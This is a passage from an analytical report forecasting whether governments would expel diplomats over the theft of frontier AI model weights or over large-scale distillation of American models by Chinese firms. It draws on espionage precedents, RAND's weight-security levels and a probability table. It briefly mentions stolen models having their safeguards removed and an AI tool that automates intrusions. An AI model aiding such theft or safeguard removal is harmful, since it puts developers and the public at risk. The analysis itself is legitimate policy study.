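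Expulsion suits this kind of copying even less than it suits hacking. The copier uses the same service as a paying customer, doesn't break into any systems and can work from an office in China. The accused are companies, so Washington would have to show that the Chinese state directed them before it could reasonably punish the state's diplomats. Even then, the embassy's staff would have had no part in the copying.

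Developers can take most of the more practical measures, such as closing suspicious accounts, limiting how much one customer can ask and restricting access from some countries. Governments can make the copying less useful by controlling access to chips, because a company that has collected millions of answers still needs computing power to train on them. They can also sanction the companies. The White House accusation did not noticeably disturb relations, and Trump flew to Beijing the following month with a delegation of business leaders.

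Governments can also prosecute insiders who take the technology. An American court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer with ties to Chinese companies, of stealing some 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure and sentenced him to just under a year in prison.

### China's complaint about American spying

The United States also spies on Chinese technology companies. In September 2026 a senior CIA official reportedly said that the United States was expanding its espionage against China, and that Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were "legitimate intelligence targets". China's commerce ministry protested on 11 September, according to China Daily's *China firmly against US espionage activities* (2026). The ministry told Washington to stop and threatened measures under China's Counter-Espionage Law.

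The ministry accused Washington of hypocrisy, since the United States had long condemned spying for commercial advantage. Washington has usually distinguished spying to protect national security, which it does, from stealing secrets for its own companies, which it says it does not do. The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi was based on that distinction. It is hard to apply to AI because the same chip or model can be used by an army and a shopping website, and the CIA official reportedly spoke of economic as well as military threats.

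Expelling diplomats for spying is harder to justify when both countries openly do it. American officials felt this awkwardness over the theft of personnel records in 2015, and it now applies to spying on AI companies. Expulsions also become riskier, because the CIA presumably has officers in China whom it would not want to lose in return. China did not announce any expulsions over the CIA official's remarks either. It threatened to use domestic law, which would affect Chinese employees and foreign business people more than American diplomats.

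### Why no expulsion followed

All these cases occurred while Washington and Beijing were trying to improve relations. Trump visited Beijing in May, Xi visited Washington, and the two were due to meet again within a week of Jensen Huang's resignation. Mint's *Nvidia scandal threatens China’s charm offensive ahead of Trump summit* described the scandal as a threat to Xi's claim to have stabilised the relationship. Trump later said that he had spoken to Xi about Jensen Huang and that Xi had called him "brilliant". These remarks suggest that Trump was not preparing to punish an intelligence operation.

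The thaw is only one possible reason why no diplomat is known to have lost his post. Nobody has publicly identified an accredited officer in the Nvidia case, the evidence against Alice Huang is disputed, and Trump had a personal and economic interest in protecting the company. It is unclear from this case which of these reasons mattered.

The 2020 closing of the Houston consulate is a useful comparison because Trump was president both times. His officials closed it without naming an operation. In 2026 they closed no consulate, although they had a named woman, a known period of contact with an intelligence officer and a target at the centre of the AI industry. The state of relations and what the president wanted from them seem to have mattered more than the strength of the evidence. But these are only two cases, and the election probably influenced the timing of the Houston order.

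No case made public in 2026 involved an American or European service catching an accredited Chinese officer paying an engineer at an AI company, though such a case would be the most informative. The Dutch case of 2020 comes closest, but the officers were Russian, and the Netherlands had much less to lose from a quarrel with Moscow than the United States has from one with Beijing.

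## Would the theft of frontier AI model weights lead to expulsions?

A government would probably expel a foreign embassy officer who paid an employee to copy the weights of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time), but it would probably expel nobody if a foreign state's hackers copied them from abroad. These predictions are based on thefts of other things, because no government or company has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights.

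### Whether it has already happened

None of the known incidents involved the theft of frontier model weights. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its products. SC Media's *OpenAI breach in 2023 raises national security concerns* (2024) relays a New York Times report that the company told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual, and he took no customer information.

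In February 2026, Google's threat analysts had seen more attempts to copy models by querying them, but no direct attacks on frontier models (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse*). By September, they warned that hackers were "increasingly targeting AI assets", including proprietary models and source code (CNN, *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*).

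The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the leading laboratories stood at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Anthropic replied that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

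The scale comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, and levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop the operations of leading intelligence services. If the Financial Times is right, a capable state could probably steal the weights now.

### Two large thefts and two responses

Two of the intelligence "coups" in the Belfer Center study suggest that whether a theft leads to expulsions depends partly on where the spy's handlers live. Officers posted to Washington collected the packages that Robert Hanssen left for them in the Virginia suburbs, and his arrest led to mass expulsions. The Chinese hackers who took the American personnel records did not, as far as anyone knows, use an embassy, and the United States announced no expulsions.

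In the Belfer Center study, Chris Taylor rated each case on seven factors, and these two match on five. In both, the United States was the more powerful country, its relations with the spying state were "complicated", the publicity was heavy, the spying state denied everything, and the American public was not unusually sensitive to the subject. They differ only in that he rated Hanssen's spying as more egregious and its timing as notable. His factors do not include where the handlers lived. Hanssen's handlers were in Washington, in posts that Russia wanted to keep, so the United States had someone to expel.

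These two cases are still not a clean test. Moscow executed some of the agents Hanssen betrayed, which could explain the anger even if the role of embassies didn't matter. Washington also used the affair to reduce the number of Russian intelligence officers in the United States, and Russia was again the country that lost diplomats, while China lost none.

The SolarWinds hack is an exception, because Washington expelled ten Russian officials even though the hackers worked from Russia. Remote theft can lead to expulsions if relations are already bad and the government has other grievances to cite.

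### Four kinds of theft

The percentages in the table are for a theft in the United States, once Washington has decided who was responsible. They are rough judgements based on the cases, and someone who weighed the cases differently could reasonably move most of them by ten or fifteen points.

| Theft | Chance of an announced expulsion | Likely scale | More likely penalties | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
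| Hackers working from abroad | 10% if China did it, 35% if Russia did | Usually nobody, otherwise about ten people | Charges, sanctions, export controls | Fairly high for China, low for Russia |
| An employee run by an officer under official cover | 65% for a Chinese officer, 85% for a Russian one | One or two people | Prison for the employee | High |
| A stolen model that then causes serious harm | 50%, and more if people die | Dozens of people, perhaps a consulate | Sanctions, retaliation by hacking | Low |
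| A theft by an ally | 10% | One or two people | A quiet recall, prison for the employee | Moderate |

**Hackers working from abroad.** Since 2014 American officials have blamed China for at least six large intrusions: those by Unit 61398, the theft of personnel records, the theft of jet engine designs, the campaign charged in December 2018, Exchange and Salt Typhoon. None led to an announced expulsion. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so that six cases without an expulsion don't produce a forecast of zero. It puts the chance of an expulsion in the next case at (0 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2), or about 12%. The rule assumes the next case will be like the others, which may be wrong for something as important as a frontier model. The count leaves out the two hackers whom prosecutors charged on the day Washington ordered the Houston consulate to close, because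 the Justice Department said the events were unrelated.

A possible seventh case appeared on 4 December 2026, when the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of using ARTEX, an AI tool that automates intrusions, to get into systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that the CIA system was unclassified and that investigators do not yet know whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive. Donald Trump played down concerns about Chinese espionage, saying "We spy on China, they spy on us", which makes expulsions over the hacking seem unlikely.

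The usual penalties would fall on companies. In September 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened Chinese firms that covertly copy American models with sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to a company (CNN). He did not mention diplomats. One company's record suggests that a listing may not stop the copying, though it sounds harsher than the loss of an attaché. Washington put Zhipu, now called Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025. By mid-2026, according to American agencies cited in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the company had taken billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

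**If an officer under official cover directed the employee who stole the weights**, Washington would probably expel the officer and perhaps a colleague. The employee would face up to 15 years in prison under American economic espionage law. The precedent is strong. The Dutch and Norwegian cases of 2020 and many Soviet ones ended in expulsions, and Washington expelled the Chinese officials it caught in 1987 and 2019. The main uncertainty is whether Washington would announce the expulsions, since it kept quiet about those in 2019.

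China may have little need to take this risk. Besides trained officers and recruited agents, its intelligence services rely on citizens whom Chinese law obliges to help when asked (CBS News). An officer can stay in China and approach an engineer who comes home to see his parents. A theft run from an embassy, the kind most likely to bring expulsions, is therefore one of the less likely ways for China to get the weights. Russia has a longer history of running sources from embassies, but it has fewer officers left in the West and fewer chips for running stolen models.

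Better computer security could change this. The weights of a large model take up a lot of storage, and RAND's report recommends hardening the systems through which people can reach them and reducing the number of people with access. If laboratories do that well, a foreign service may need an insider and someone nearby to meet them, which would make expulsions matter more than they do now.

A stolen model could cause serious harm if the thief used it to shut down a hospital network, or published it and a criminal gang did so. Violence has brought the heaviest diplomatic responses, and Albania's break with Iran shows that a destructive cyberattack from abroad can bring one too. If people died, their government would want a heavy and visible response, and allies might join it.

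Confidence is low because investigators would have to establish both that a particular stolen model did the damage and that a particular state had stolen it. If they succeeded at each half the time, they would succeed at both only about a quarter of the time. Even the first could be hard, because victims see the attack but not the model files behind it. The state responsible may also have no diplomats to expel. North Korea has no embassy in Washington, and the United States responded to the 2014 hacking of Sony Pictures with sanctions.

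An expulsion in this situation would punish the harm more than the theft, so a state that stole a model and used it quietly for research or spying would have little to fear from such a policy.

**Theft by an ally.** Allies have usually settled cases of industrial spying in private. In the Belfer Center figures, 21.4% of exposed operations between allies had serious consequences, but few of those operations were industrial spying. The study cites the muted reaction to Operation SOCIALIST, in which Britain's signals intelligence agency allegedly hacked a Belgian target. It also discusses why Israel faced much more serious consequences over Jonathan Pollard than over Ben-Ami Kadish. Both men gave Israel American military secrets. Pollard received a life sentence, while Kadish, whom prosecutors charged only in 2008, was fined $50,000.

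Allies sometimes expel each other's spies. In 1995 France asked Washington to withdraw five Americans, most of them diplomats, whom it accused of political and economic espionage. In 2014 Germany told the head of the CIA's Berlin office to leave after prosecutors began investigating two suspected American informants. Both cases involved intelligence officers stationed in the country and human sources, and both host governments had domestic reasons to look firm. If an ally stole model weights by hacking, the victim's government would probably protest angrily in private without expelling anyone.

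### Reasons to expect a stronger response

American officials now talk about AI as they once talked about nuclear technology and, more recently, telecommunications. In September 2026 three agencies accused Chinese firms of large-scale distillation, which they thought the Chinese government probably knew about. Nick Andersen, who was running the American cybersecurity agency CISA, said the campaigns "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies" (Help Net Security). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models, with a section of recommendations on penalizing "illicit extraction".

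A government that thinks this way would react strongly to the theft of the weights themselves, but not necessarily with diplomatic measures. The House report opens by comparing Chinese models to the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE. Washington dealt with those companies by restricting their suppliers and paying American carriers to remove their equipment, and it did not expel Chinese diplomats over them. The comparison suggests that Congress would take the same approach again.

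The closure of China's Houston consulate is a better argument for expecting a strong response, because it showed that a lack of public evidence would not stop a president who wanted to act. China still has a consulate in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and Google and Meta are within an hour's drive. If weights were stolen, that consulate would be an obvious one for Washington to close, even if the hackers had worked from elsewhere. Washington closed Russia's consulate in the same city in 2017.

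Closing China's consulate in San Francisco would be a much bigger step than closing the one in Houston was in 2020. Beijing could hardly respond by closing a post as minor as the American consulate in Chengdu, as it did then. Shanghai would be an obvious choice, and it matters far more to American business. The closure would also inconvenience a large Chinese-American population that had no part in the theft. It is the only severe response that past cases make plausible, but only a president who had already given up on good relations with China, or who was facing an election, would order it.

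Stolen weights could also provoke more anger than a stolen design because others can use them sooner. A radar drawing helps an air force ten years later, but a model with its safeguards removed could help someone attack the country it came from within a month. Officials who feared such an attack might respond before it happened.

### Reasons to expect a weaker one

Attribution is often too slow or too secret to lead to an expulsion. The nearest precedent in importance is the theft of the atomic bomb's design. Anatoly Yakovlev, the Soviet vice-consul in New York who ran one of the couriers, had been home for more than three years when American prosecutors charged him in 1950. The United States expelled Russian diplomats four months after the SolarWinds hack was discovered, which is about as long as a frontier model currently stays ahead of freely available ones. By the time a government was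 ready to punish a theft of weights, the stolen model might be worth little and the anger might have faded.

Secrecy is another cause of delay. Marco Rubio's memo about Alice Huang, the businesswoman in the Nvidia case, drew on intercepted communications, and officials did not bring it to a briefing in November 2026 although both congressional intelligence committees had asked to see it (CBS News). A government that learned of a theft by intercepting the thief's communications might delay its response so that it could keep intercepting them.

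The company may not want anyone to know either. OpenAI kept quiet about a much smaller loss in 2023, and a developer whose main product was stolen would have investors and customers to worry about. The law doesn't always require it to disclose the theft. California's statute on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report the theft of weights to the state only when it results in death or injury.

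AI companies readily accuse their rivals, however. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had disrupted distillation by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). American developers also share information about such attempts with one another (Semafor's *US accuses China of AI theft*). But complaining of being copied makes a company look successful, so Anthropic's openness is only modest evidence of what any company would do after a theft of its weights, which would make it look careless. Even if the company stayed silent, the government might find out on its own.

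Expelling Chinese officers over AI would also invite Beijing to expel Americans who are trying to gather similar information about Chinese AI from the few posts Washington has left in China.

On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States announced a channel with China for handling AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the most advanced systems, Axios reported. Governments tend to mute their complaints during talks like these. According to the Belfer Center study, an exposed operation against Germany in 2007 had little effect partly because the German chancellor was visiting Beijing. Expulsions would also be most likely to damage the incident channel in the days after a dangerous model had been stolen, when the channel would be most useful.

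The dialogue could also make expulsions more likely. It gives Washington a private place to complain first, as Britain complained to Moscow before Operation FOOT, and a government that has been ignored in private can more easily justify acting in public. For now, though, the reasons for restraint are more convincing because the events of 2026 have tested them. The administration accused China of copying American models in both April and September, and the summit that followed each accusation went ahead.

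### Whether a threat made in advance would help

A government could also try to deter the theft of model weights by warning in advance that it would close one of the responsible country's consulates or cut a fixed number of its diplomatic posts.

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye lists four ways to deter attacks: the threat of punishment, defences good enough to make the attempt futile, entanglement (the attacker would damage something he also depends on), and norms that make the act shameful. An announced expulsion policy would be a threat of punishment. It would work by making expulsion more likely once a theft has been attributed, but it would not make attribution more likely.

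That limits how much it can achieve. In the invented example from the start, the host attributes 40% of thefts and expels someone in a quarter of those cases, so the overall chance of punishment is 10%. If the host always carried out its threat, the chance would rise to 40%. If the penalty were the loss of a consulate of Houston's size, worth about $300 million on the assumptions of the break-even example, the expected cost to the thief would rise from $30 million to $120 million. A two-month-old model worth $250 million would still be worth stealing unless the penalty exceeded $625 million. If the host could attribute only 10% of thefts, the expected cost would be $30 million even if it punished every theft it attributed. Spending money on identifying thieves may deter them better than a sterner warning.

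A threat also has to come with a promise. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to develop the theory, pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "one more step and I shoot" only works if the other person believes he will not be shot for standing still. The Houston closure did badly on this count because Washington did not tell Beijing what to stop doing. A threat about weights could at least be precise, because a copy of the files has either been taken or not, whereas nobody has agreed on when distillation becomes theft.

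Governments have tried something similar. When Britain expelled the 105 Soviet officials in 1971, it announced that the embassy or trade delegation would permanently lose the post of any official later sent home for spying. The mass expulsion, rather than this threat, probably explains most of the fall in Soviet spying that followed. The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking, which followed a threat of sanctions, was at best a temporary success.

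AI-security research also suggests that the threat of expulsions would do little to deter the most capable attackers. RAND's top category of attacker is a state operation with as many as a thousand experts and a budget of up to $1 billion, working for years with the legal protection of its own government. A state that had committed itself to that extent would already have accepted a risk larger than the loss of a consulate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) goes further and expects great powers to spy on each other's most advanced AI projects, and to sabotage them if they seem close to a decisive advantage. A government that believes it is facing permanent inferiority will not be deterred by the expulsion of a few officers. In *AI 2027*, a speculative but informed fictional forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025), China steals the weights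 of the leading American model and the president responds with cyberattacks on the Chinese company.

These writers mostly describe a thief who wants the weights very badly. An intelligence service that sees them as one target among many might be more cautious, and the threat of expulsions could push it towards a different target. The threat would also have drawbacks for the host country. The host would have to carry it out even against an ally, or other countries would conclude that it was negotiable. Trump's remark that both the United States and China spy makes the threat hard to issue, since Beijing would have little reason to believe it.

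Making the theft less useful is probably a better use of effort. The September advisory suggests that providers who confirm malicious distillation should secretly alter the answers they give the people behind it (Help Net Security), which is similar to what American agencies did with the Soviet shopping list in 1982. Nobody has proposed an equally simple method for stolen weights.

### Signs that should change the estimate

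Some developments would make expulsions more likely than the table suggests:

- Prosecutors charge an AI laboratory's employee and say that his handler worked at an embassy or consulate.
- Several allies publicly attribute a theft together and announce penalties at the same time, which they did not do over Exchange.
- Lawmakers require developers to report any theft of weights, whether or not somebody has been hurt.
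- The AI dialogue lapses, or the United States reduces its own staff in China and so has fewer people to lose.
- Officials start to talk about the San Francisco consulate in the way they talked about Houston in July 2020.

Other developments would make expulsions less likely. If open models close the remaining gap with frontier models, stolen weights will be worth less and their theft will cause less of a dispute. If Washington and Beijing use their new channel to settle a complaint about copying, they will have a precedent for settling later complaints there. The effect of new sanctions on Chinese AI companies is harder to predict, since they would show that Washington was willing to impose penalties but might also substitute for expulsions.

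The ARTEX breaches are the nearest test. If Washington formally blames China for them and expels nobody, the count becomes zero expulsions in seven cases, and Laplace's estimate falls only slightly, from about 12% to 11%. One expulsion would raise it to 22%.
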